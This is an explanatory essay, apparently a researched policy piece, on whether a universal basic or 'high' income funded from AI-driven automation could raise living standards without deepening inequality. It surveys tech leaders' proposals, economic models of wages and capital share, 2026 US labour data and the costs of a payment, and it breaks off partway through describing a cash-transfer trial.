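# Universal high income and automation: could it raise living standards rather than deepen inequality?

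## What is the difference between a basic income and a high income?

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from a government to every individual, with no income test or work requirement. A universal high income is a newer and looser idea: a universal payment large enough for a comfortable life without wages, which a government would fund from the output of a highly productive automated economy. Philosophers and economists have argued about basic income for decades. The phrase "universal high income" is associated mostly with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who has used it since 2023 when discussing artificial intelligence (AI) and robots.

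Most households live on wages. If robots, computing hardware and AI systems come to produce most goods and services with little human labour, the money from selling them will go to whoever owns this automated capital, meaning the machines and the firms that hold them. People who own none of it and can no longer earn a wage will then depend on the owners sharing the money or on the state making them share it. A basic income, a small payment to everyone, would keep these people out of destitution, while a high income could give them a standard of living that only the well-off have now.

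### Payments with and without an income test

The usual definition of a basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and campaigners. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is regular, which excludes one-off grants, and it is in cash, which excludes food parcels and vouchers. It goes to individuals rather than households, so two people who share a flat get two payments. It is universal, and it is unconditional, so nobody has to prove poverty, hold a job or show willingness to take one.

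Torry (2024) points out in *Basic Income A Brief History of the Idea* that the definition of a basic income doesn't specify how large the payment is, who counts as "all", or how often a "periodic" payment is made. A country could meet the definition by sending every adult citizen a few dollars once a year.

A guaranteed minimum income, by contrast, tops up only people whose income falls below a set level. With a floor of 20,000 a year, a person who earns 12,000 receives 8,000 and a person who earns 25,000 receives nothing. The weakness is that anyone below the floor gains nothing from earning a little more, because each extra unit of wages reduces the top-up by the same amount.

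A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, softens this by withdrawing the payment gradually. The Canadian province of Ontario tried a scheme of this type, described in an explainer from the London School of Economics. A single person received up to $16,989 a year, less half of any earnings, so someone who earned $10,000 kept a payment of $11,989 and had $21,989 in total. The payment reached zero at earnings of about $34,000. A couple received up to $24,027, well below twice the single rate. Ontario called this a basic income pilot, but the payment was neither unconditional nor individual, because it depended on earnings and living arrangements.

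A basic income and a negative income tax can leave people with the same income. Suppose a negative income tax pays people half the gap between their earnings and 40,000. Someone with no earnings gets 20,000, and a worker who earns 12,000 gets 14,000, for a total of 26,000. A basic income of 20,000 for everybody, with a 50 per cent tax on all earnings, gives the same results. The person without earnings has 20,000, and the worker keeps 6,000 of the wages and has 26,000. If the negative income tax comes with a 50 per cent tax on earnings above 40,000, the two systems match at every level of earnings. The government pays out and collects much more under the basic income, however, because it sends money to everyone, including the rich, and takes much of it back in tax. Gross figures for the cost of a basic income include all the money paid out, while net figures include only what some people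 gain and others lose after tax.

Automation also shrinks the difference in cost between a universal payment and a guaranteed minimum income, which only tops people up to a floor. In a village of 100 adults with a floor of 20,000 a year, the top-ups cost 200,000 a year if ten people have no income and everyone else earns more than the floor. If ninety people have no income, they cost 1.8 million, close to the 2 million cost of paying everyone 20,000.

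American usage also includes "guaranteed income," which the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* reserves for unconditional cash paid to a chosen group of residents. Many trials that the press calls basic income trials are guaranteed income trials by this definition.

### Two meanings of "high"

A universal high income keeps the five features of a basic income but changes the amount. People disagree about whether it deserves a new name. Some supporters of basic income take "basic" to mean enough for basic needs, which would make a high income something different. Others take it to mean a base, the amount a person has before any wages or profits, which can be as high as the economy allows. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the political philosopher Karl Widerquist calls the new phrase little more than a rebranding. He notes that he and the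 Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs have argued for decades for the highest sustainable payment without thinking that it needed another label.

He is right that the two payments are of the same kind, but separate words for them are still useful because preventing destitution and replacing a good salary place very different demands on an economy. Here "basic" refers to the first and "high" to the second.

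"High" has an ambiguity of its own, and much of the argument about automation turns on it. A payment can be high because it is a large sum or because it is a large share of what the economy produces. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

payment per person = share of output paid out × output per person

Suppose output is 75,000 per person and the state pays out 20 per cent of it, so everyone gets 15,000. Automation then raises output tenfold, to 750,000 per person, while the state cuts the share to 4 per cent, so everyone gets 30,000. People who live on the payment can buy twice as much if prices stay the same, but the share of output paid to the public is a fifth of what it was. A politician could truthfully describe this as a generous income for all or as a historic shift of wealth to the owners of machines.

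The size of a payment is best judged by what it buys, which depends on prices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has predicted a "forever deflationary world" in which gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of everything an economy produces, might plummet, as Fortune (2026) reported. In such a world, where prices keep falling, a payment could shrink in dollars and still buy more each year.

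### Five terms for dividing up an economy

Economists split national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. In an imaginary village of 100 people, 90 are workers who earn 50,000 each, or 4.5 million in total. The other 10 own the workshops and the land and receive 300,000 each, or 3 million in total. The village's income is 7.5 million, so the labour share is 60 per cent and the capital share is 40 per cent. Real people often belong to both groups, such as a nurse whose pension fund holds shares, but the calculation is the same.

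These shares show how income is split between types of income, while the Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is split between people. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. In the village the average gap is 45,000 and the average income is 75,000, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.30. A high capital share produces inequality only when few people hold the capital. If everyone in the village owned an equal part of the workshops and the land, the capital share could stay at 40 per cent while the Gini coefficient fell sharply.

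The capital share consists of a normal return and economic rent, and the difference matters for taxing it. The normal return is just enough to make an investment worthwhile. If savers can earn 5 per cent elsewhere at similar risk, a robot that costs 100,000 must bring in about 5,000 a year after repairs and wear, or nobody will buy it. Economic rent is anything above that. If only one company knows how to build the robot and it brings in 12,000 a year, 7,000 of that is rent. Land also produces rent, since a plot in a city centre earns its owner a large income that the owner did nothing to create.

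The robot is still worth building if a tax takes only part of the 7,000, but not if it cuts into the 5,000. That is why economists say that taxing rent does not, in theory, discourage production. In practice, a tax office cannot easily tell the two amounts apart, and a company may have done years of risky research to earn the 7,000.

### Who proposes what

Musk's position has changed over ten years. In 2016 he told CNBC there was a good chance automation would lead to a universal basic income. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 he said, "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income." Gioino (2026) traces these statements in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* and notes that Musk did not explain the difference. Musk made his most concrete proposal on 17 April 2026, when he wrote on X that "checks issued by the Federal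 government" were the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. In the same post, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said the programme would not cause inflation because machines would produce so much.

Musk's later remarks differ. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that money would not matter in 2036, in which case a cheque would not matter either. At the White House on 29 September he repeated that the likely outcome was a universal high income, and Hilotin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that he also played down fears of mass unemployment, arguing that jobs have always changed. On *The Tim Pool Show* on 6 December, he renamed the idea "universal epic income" and put it five to ten years away. When Pool asked where ordinary people would get the money to buy from him, Musk answered that they could rent robots and live on what the robots earned, and that a contractor,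 for example, might run a team of twenty.

Renting robots is a business, and business income is neither universal nor guaranteed. If everyone can rent twenty robots, competition will push the price of their work down towards the cost of the lease, and the contractor's twentyfold income will disappear. Musk's April post is his only statement that describes a universal high income in the sense defined above, and it doesn't specify an amount or a tax.

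Altman first backed cash payments, through a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. The participants had low incomes, so in the Stanford terms this was a guaranteed income. By May 2024 he was suggesting that "universal basic compute", a personal allotment of the computing power that runs AI, might replace cash. He later told the podcaster Theo Von that he wanted people to own a share of whatever AI creates. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him calling for "universal extreme wealth for everybody". He told the head of *The Atlantic* that he had lost some of his faith in universal basic income, in an interview that The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates to 30 April 2026.

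Altman argued that a fixed payment may be useful but does not provide what people will need "as the balance between labor and capital shifts", as quoted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. His argument bears on the two meanings of "high" because a fixed payment stays the same as capital's share of income grows, while an ownership stake grows with it. He was vague about what people should own, saying it could be "in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had more specifically proposed a public wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for public spending or dividends, together with taxes on AI-driven returns and on automated labour, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

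Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given the most conventional account. In a January 2026 essay he called for governments to redistribute wealth, most obviously through progressive taxation (Fortune, 2026). In June he went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which warns of an economy stuck on "the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He proposes that governments first measure job losses, then slow them with wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. He supports "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets) could fund a universal basic income, and mentions universal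 capital accounts as an alternative.

Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, an article on BIEN's website, groups Amodei with Musk and Altman. But Amodei wants to prevent lasting job loss, sees basic income as a fallback, and wants to support only some people. He also does not promise a high income, though he expects fast growth to provide the tax base for "shared prosperity".

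Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, has said less than the other three. In a Stanford event transcript that McDowell (2026) published in June, he insists that the benefits of AI must reach everyone and says that a world without scarcity will need a new type of economic system. He asks economists to work out what that system should be, and is somewhat astonished that so few have started. A year earlier, he told CNN that society would have to find a way of "distributing all the additional productivity" from AI (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*). In a July 2026 essay quoted by Reece (2026), he leaves open which economic models would let everyone thrive. These statements are about distribution in general, and do not make him a supporter of a universal high income.

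All four men run companies that would own a good part of the automated capital. Tesla began early production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in October 2026, and Musk wants to build about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI models. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* remarks drily that the payment is the least Musk could do, given what he stands to earn when his robots replace workers.

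The details of their proposals should be compared with their interests in the outcome, though having an interest does not make any of them wrong. In his post, Musk asks the federal government to write the cheques but does not say who would fund them. Altman's compute allotment would give people a product of the type his own company sells. Amodei names taxes that firms like his would pay, which goes against his financial interest, but he does not define which companies are "relevant" or set a rate. Weeks objects that if companies provide the safety net, people come to depend on corporations for what they should have as citizens, and concludes that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes.

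### A basic-income scholar's reply

Widerquist, who answered Musk's post three days after it appeared, agrees that a universal payment can be far more than subsistence, that a government transfer is the right instrument, and that automation makes a high payment more affordable each year. For the last point, he cites an estimate he made with the economist Jack Rossbach that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would have cost over 9 per cent of GDP half a century ago and would cost 2.67 per cent today. A figure that small must be a net cost. A commentary that Rajan quotes puts the gross cost of $10,000 a year for every American at more than $3 trillion.

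He disagrees with Musk about who should pay. He argues that extra output will not reliably cover the payments every year, so people with the highest incomes must pay more tax. He also disputes that unemployment is the main problem. After fifty years of heavy automation, American unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s. In his account, automation has instead brought low wages, insecure work and growth whose gains went mostly to the richest 1 per cent, so a basic income is already needed.

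Widerquist's claim that most Americans have shared "little if at all" in growth is contestable. Estimates of how much middle incomes have grown since the 1970s vary widely with the price index and the treatment of taxes and benefits, and his claim is at the pessimistic end. The record on unemployment is firmer, but it comes from fifty years of machines, such as spreadsheets and assembly robots, that replaced particular tasks. Amodei argues that AI substitutes for human thinking in general and does so faster, and that record cannot settle whether he is right. Widerquist's argument does establish that a payment could be worthwhile without mass unemployment, and that growth alone has not spread its gains evenly.

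### Two tests

To judge whether a universal payment has made automation benefit the public, we can ask whether most people are better off than they were before automation, and whether the gap between owners and others is smaller than it was then. Almost any payment looks good if the comparison is instead with full automation and no sharing.

In the village example, a universal payment can raise most people's incomes while inequality grows. Suppose machines multiply the village's output by ten, to 75 million, and all ninety workers lose their wages. The village then shares out 10 per cent of output equally, giving each of its 100 residents 75,000. Former workers receive 50 per cent more than the 50,000 they used to earn. The ten owners keep the rest of the output and now have about 6.8 million each. Their income rises from six times a worker's to 91 times a former worker's, and the Gini coefficient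 rises from 0.30 to 0.81. Sharing out about 7 per cent of output would be enough to match the old wage, but returning inequality to its original level would require sharing out two thirds.

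## What happens to incomes if machines can do most work and nothing is shared?

The village example assumed that all ninety workers lose their wages when the machines arrive. But two centuries of new machinery have made workers in industrial countries much richer. Economists who expect AI to break this pattern argue that earlier machines needed people to run them, and that machines able to do every task will not.

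### Why more machines have raised wages

A carpenter with one hammer builds far more than a carpenter with none. A second hammer is useful as a spare, but a third adds almost nothing. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal product, and under competition an input earns roughly that amount. So if the number of hammers grows faster than the number of carpenters, each hammer earns less. Carpenters become the scarce input, and employers bid up their pay. Inputs that raise each other's value in this way are called complements.

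In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare capital to water. If a few people own all the oases in a desert, they can charge a great deal. An owner who digs another well earns more but slightly lowers the price for everyone. If all the owners keep digging until water is abundant, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income ends up lower than it was at the start, while the people who drink the water benefit.

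Whether capital behaves like that water depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An imaginary village produces 100 a year, split evenly between workers and owners, and has machines worth 100. The owners then increase their machines to 400 while the number of workers stays the same. The results below use a standard formula, Y = [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r), where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is labour (also 100 units), σ is the elasticity and r is 1 − 1/σ.

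| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| 2 | 225 | 75 | 150 | 33% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 250 | 50 | 200 | 20% |

If the number of machines quadruples and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, the owners earn less than before. At an elasticity of 2, wages rise by half, even though the labour share falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, wages don't change, because each new machine adds its own output without making any worker more productive.

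A falling labour share does not necessarily mean that workers are getting poorer. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy where output needs ordinary capital as well as workers and AI. In this model, more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above 1. It lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3, because competition from AI then outweighs the gain from a larger economy.

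In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty argued that capital has replaced labour easily for centuries, so saving by the rich keeps raising their share of income. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries. A review they cite of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the United States. They also argue that if machines could already multiply without workers, every improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, yet the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

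They expect AI to change the elasticity itself. Once robots can do the work of the hands as well as the hammer, an extra machine is still useful when there is no one to operate it.

### Three cases of automation

How far this goes depends on how many tasks machines can take over. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) distinguish three cases in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their framework, production needs both thinking, which people or AI software can supply, and physical capital, which includes buildings, computer chips and robots. Neither is much use alone, since a robot needs instructions and instructions need something to carry them out. The economists assume that AI grows faster than human thinking can and that governments do nothing, then work out each input's eventual share of income.

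| Case | Human work | Physical capital | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Everything that capital doesn't get | A stable share, between 0 and 100% | 0% |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Everything that capital doesn't get | A stable share, between 0 and 100% | 0% |
| AI does all essential tasks alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |

AI software ends up with no income in every case because it is easy to copy. Once there is plenty of it, another copy adds little, and income goes to whatever is still scarce.

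While AI remains a tool, human thinking is scarce. An architect's office with unlimited drawing software still needs an architect to decide what to build, so the architect's time becomes expensive while the software becomes cheap. When AI can do some essential tasks alone, workers move to the remaining ones. Legal drafting might cost almost nothing while courts still need human judges, and people would then spend a growing share of their money on the work machines can't do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. AI's share of income may rise for a long time before this effect takes hold, and inequality rises with it, but both eventually fall.

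If AI can do every essential task, displaced workers have no other work to move into. AI can run on whatever hardware exists, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners collect nearly all income. Inequality may temporarily exceed its long-run level during the transition, because ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. Growiec and colleagues also sketch futures in which AI systems, rather than people, control the proceeds. Income gaps between people could then be fairly small, but only because people as a group would receive little of the growth.

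The framework deliberately leaves open how firms compete, so it cannot rule out that a few AI companies keep their prices high and hold a large share of income permanently. It also gives no dates for its long-run limits. If a fall in the labour share took forty years to reverse, the reversal would come too late to help a worker who is fifty now.

Much also depends on what counts as a task that only people can do. Trammell and Patel argue that even if people always want to watch human athletes, full automation requires only a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't rapidly shift their spending to the human version.

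### When wages rise and when they collapse

The three cases don't show what happens to wages along the way. Korinek and Suh (2024) model that path in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do the tasks up to a frontier that advances each year, and only people can do the rest.

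When plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do, output rises, and a richer economy pays more for the tasks people still perform. But displaced workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. If the stock of machines is fixed, wages therefore rise and then fall as automation spreads.

Labour stops being scarce once the automated fraction of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K and L are the amounts of capital and labour in comparable units. With equal amounts, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91 per cent. In an example with that much capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent shortly afterwards.

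A common objection is that people will move to other jobs, because they keep a comparative advantage in something however good AI becomes. Bourne (2026) makes this argument in *Debatable*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. In Korinek and Suh's model, people do move and still have jobs after the drop, but each then earns only as much as a machine doing the same work. Comparative advantage implies that there will be work worth hiring people to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

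Owners can delay or prevent the drop in wages by building machines quickly, because more machines make people scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether saving, which pays for new machines, keeps up with automation. Suppose the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage each year without ever reaching zero. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing as long as that percentage is below 18, and they grow fastest at 9. Above 18, they fall to a machine's earnings and stay there.

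The 18 per cent figure is how fast the stock of machines can grow in the long run if an economy saves 56 per cent of its output, which is more than twice what rich countries typically save. At a saving rate of 25 per cent, the same formula gives a threshold of only 2.5 per cent a year, so much slower automation would be enough to make wages fall.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Under business as usual, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and output and wages grow at about the pace of the past century. If machines become able to do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that period ends, while output growth settles at 18 per cent a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse too, but they start to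 recover around the ninth year, when the stock of machines has caught up.

Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. If 10 per cent of income goes to something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarce. A society could hold wages up by reserving enough jobs for people, perhaps those of priests and judges, or by slowing automation, but it would give up a growing fraction of output.

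### Why inequality could keep growing

If wages collapsed, most income would come from ownership, which is very unequal. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to around 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 per cent.

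Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure because rich and poor households own different assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building or running robots. Company shares would gain much more value. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. They found no direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for stock ownership, so they calculated 0.9 from these figures. Their method treats everyone within each group as owning the same amount, so the true figure is probably higher. They suggest that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

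Their claim that inequality would keep growing beyond that point depends on differences in saving and returns. Suppose two families each own machines worth 1 million that return 10 per cent a year. One family reinvests 80 per cent of that income and the other 40 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year. After fifty years the first family has 47 million and the second has 7 million. If the first family also earns a 12 per cent return, it has 98 million. In the past, so much saving would have driven returns down and wages up, which would have helped the family with less, but this does not happen when machines fully replace labour.

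Rich investors earn higher returns partly because they can buy shares in companies that others can't. Many companies grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. The usual explanation is that intangible assets, such as secret technology, have become more important. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, and a company can make them less valuable by describing them in public. Small investors therefore offer less for such a firm than a fund with its own analysts does, so the firm stays private.

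Extreme inequality would strengthen this tendency, since a company gains little from selling shares to a public with almost no money. The two authors acknowledge that AI might also weaken it, by making such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. New founders at least add new people to the rich, but that would end if AI systems founded the companies.

Trammell and Patel conclude that without a global, progressive tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. Poor countries, they add, would lose the advantage of cheap labour that has let them catch up. They acknowledge that their conclusion assumes a long, stable future in which wars don't destroy the fortunes and heirs don't spend them. They argue that AI could make such a future more likely, for example by helping people control what happens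 to their wealth after they die.

### A rising share is not a share of 100 per cent

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make capital a better substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income, but argues that this doesn't mean the share will reach 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if another machine is always worth buying, however many there are already.

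A machine is worth buying only if its earnings cover its loss of value as well as the normal return. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because next year's version is better. If savers also want 3 per cent a year for postponing consumption, the hardware must return 33 per cent. A $100,000 machine then has to bring in $33,000 a year, compared with $13,000 if it lost only 10 per cent of its value a year.

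In the village with an elasticity of 2, the return on another machine is 50 per cent when the stock of machines is 100 and 37.5 per cent when it is 400. The return keeps falling towards 25 per cent but never drops below it. If a machine has to return 13 per cent, the owners never stop building and the labour share sinks towards zero. If it has to return 33 per cent, they stop at a stock of about 980. Output is then 425, and workers receive 24 per cent of it, or 103, about double their original wages.

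Obsolescence may be a weaker barrier than this calculation suggests. The old machine loses value because an equally good one has become cheaper. If the price falls from $100,000 to $70,000 in a year, the next buyer needs a return of 33 per cent on $70,000, or $23,100. If it falls by another 30 per cent the following year, the buyer then needs only $16,170. More machines will become worth buying unless the value of their work falls as quickly. Albrecht expects that value to fall, since consumers will pay less for the trillionth semiconductor, but nobody knows whether it will fall faster than the price of machines.

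His argument is stronger for the decades before any such endpoint, when capital's share could rise to 50, 60 or 70 per cent while wages still mattered. He argues that a tax on capital in that period would end up lowering wages. Limits on land or energy could also halt the build-up of machines, though in Korinek and Suh's model wages then stagnate at a low level. His correction makes the problem smaller, but a capital share of 70 per cent would still be very bad for people who own nothing.

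### What the 2026 data show

American workers' share of income is the lowest on record, but there is no mass unemployment. The labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in a November speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (reported in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent, according to a quarterly series in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

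By a different measure, used by the Commerce Department, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Generative AI can't have caused the decline in workers' share of American income, which began in 2001. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. The decline also counts somewhat against the view that capital and labour are still strong complements. Trammell and Patel concede in a footnote that capital's share of American business income had recently reached as much as 44 per cent, above its historical range.

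US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and officials lowered the totals for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The labour force has shrunk by a million over the past year, which could be because people gave up looking for work, retired or immigrated in smaller numbers. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, saw great strength in the report and argued that employers have few idle people left to hire. Rainey also credits investment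 in AI with helping manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs.

Low unemployment is weak evidence about what comes later. In Korinek and Suh's example with abundant capital, wages rise until machines can do four fifths of all tasks, so a calm labour market would be normal early on even if wages later collapsed.

Signs of displacement are clearest among the young. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared, according to the review *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). But the review also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Something other than AI, such as higher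 interest rates, may therefore explain part of the fall. Studies of total employment find little effect from AI.

Bourne cites early evidence from Anthropic that unemployment has not risen in the occupations most exposed to AI, although employers in those occupations have slowed their hiring of younger workers. If companies are replacing people with AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, this mostly affects would-be applicants, who may find other work or stay in education without appearing in the unemployment figures.

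## What would a modest basic income do while most people still earn wages?

Graduates who can't find work usually can't claim American unemployment insurance, because it requires a record of recent earnings. Those without children or a disability can expect little other help. If AI first harms workers by slowing hiring, as early evidence suggests, it will hurt people whom existing benefits barely reach. A small payment to everyone would reach them without new eligibility rules.

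Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) measured this gap in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, using survey data on the cash benefits, food assistance and tax credits that American households received in 2016. Adjusted for household size, the average was $12,600 a person in households with an elderly member, $8,000 in those with a disabled member, $2,200 in those with children and $500 in the rest. In that last group, the typical household with no earnings received less than $250 a year. People under-report benefits in surveys, so the true amounts are somewhat higher, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

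Many people also don't claim benefits they are entitled to. Before 1996, only about half of the families eligible for America's main cash welfare programme claimed it, partly because of the stigma. At least 80 per cent of those eligible claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a top-up for low-paid workers that reaches further up the income scale, and recipients told interviewers that they saw it as a bonus for working. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that nobody knows how much of the difference in take-up comes from the credit's wide reach and how much from its link to work. A basic income would also reach widely, but it would not be tied to work.

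A basic income would also help people who suddenly lose earnings. Someone who loses a job has to apply for most benefits, prove a low income and wait, but a universal payment would keep arriving. In the Roosevelt Institute's *An Equal Playing Field* (2025), two long-standing advocates argue that a universal payment would therefore do more for economic security than a guaranteed income for a chosen group.

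Supporters want a modest basic income for conflicting reasons. Some expect automation to eliminate jobs and want people to be free to turn down badly paid work, so they would welcome a fall in employment. Others want to abolish welfare traps, in which people's benefits shrink so quickly as their earnings rise that working adds little to their income, and they hope employment will rise. The same trial result could therefore please one group and disappoint the other.

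### What $10,000 a year would cost

Paying $10,000 a year to each of the United States' roughly 342 million residents would cost $3.4 trillion, or about 11 per cent of GDP. Bourne calculates that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion, or half the federal budget. This implies a budget of about $7.4 trillion, so the $10,000 payment would take 46 per cent of it.

Published cost estimates vary mainly because they count different recipients and use different years. Brookings (2019) put the cost of paying only adults at about $2.5 trillion. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* compares a cost of $3 trillion to three quarters of the federal budget, a ratio that fits the smaller budget of 2017. Bourne's total covers about 308 million people, which leaves out a tenth of residents.

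These are all gross costs, and the net cost can be smaller. If ten people earn 500,000 between them, paying each of them 10,000 costs 100,000, which a 20 per cent tax on all their earnings would cover.

| Earnings | Number of people | Tax | Payment | Gain or loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 4 | 3,000 | 10,000 | +7,000 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 10,000 | +2,000 |
| 140,000 | 2 | 28,000 | 10,000 | −18,000 |

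The two high earners lose 36,000 in total and the other eight gain 36,000, so the net cost is about a third of the gross cost. Supporters of basic income usually quote net figures and opponents gross ones.

The gross cost still matters, because the tax rate has to cover it. People who earn 40,000 end up only 2,000 better off, and they keep 20 cents less of every extra dollar they earn. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Quartz, objects that governments should avoid paying money to the people they tax. A negative income tax would avoid this circular flow but would discourage extra work similarly.

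### What happens if the payment replaces other benefits

Abolishing existing benefits would not free enough money for a basic income. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost $3 trillion, while the main American benefits cost $2.3 trillion. Nearly a third of that spending is on Social Security retirement pensions, and a little under half is on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for the elderly and the poor. If those three programmes were kept, abolishing all the others would pay for only about a fifth of the basic income.

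If a basic income replaced Social Security and public health cover too, elderly people would be the main losers. The average household with a member over 65 receives $17,400 a year in Social Security and health cover worth $12,900. Hoynes and Rothstein calculate that the average senior would lose more than a third of this support, even if private insurers offered health cover at cost, which is unlikely for people who are already ill. Disabled people and poor families with children would also lose money to healthy, childless adults of working age, many of them on middle incomes. The political scientist Charles Murray has argued that a basic income could replace the whole welfare state at roughly no extra cost, but he would also abolish many other programmes, such as student loans and farm subsidies. His proposed payment is smaller, shrinks at higher incomes and is not available to people under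 21.

A basic income paid on top of existing benefits and funded by progressive taxes would instead move a great deal of money to people on low incomes. Whether a basic income helps the poor therefore depends more on which benefits a government cuts and whom it taxes than on the payment itself.

Critics reply that the same taxes would help the poor more if the money went only to them. With $300 billion a year, a government could give every resident $877 or give 30 million people $10,000 each. Brookings uses this kind of comparison to argue that targeted programmes do more good than universal ones. But officials would have to find the right 30 million people, and targeting can fail badly, as it does now for childless adults, who receive almost nothing.

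### What people do with the money

A common fear is that people who receive cash will stop working. The largest recent American test of this was a trial that Altman backed through OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory he founded. It gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions from 2020 to 2023, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

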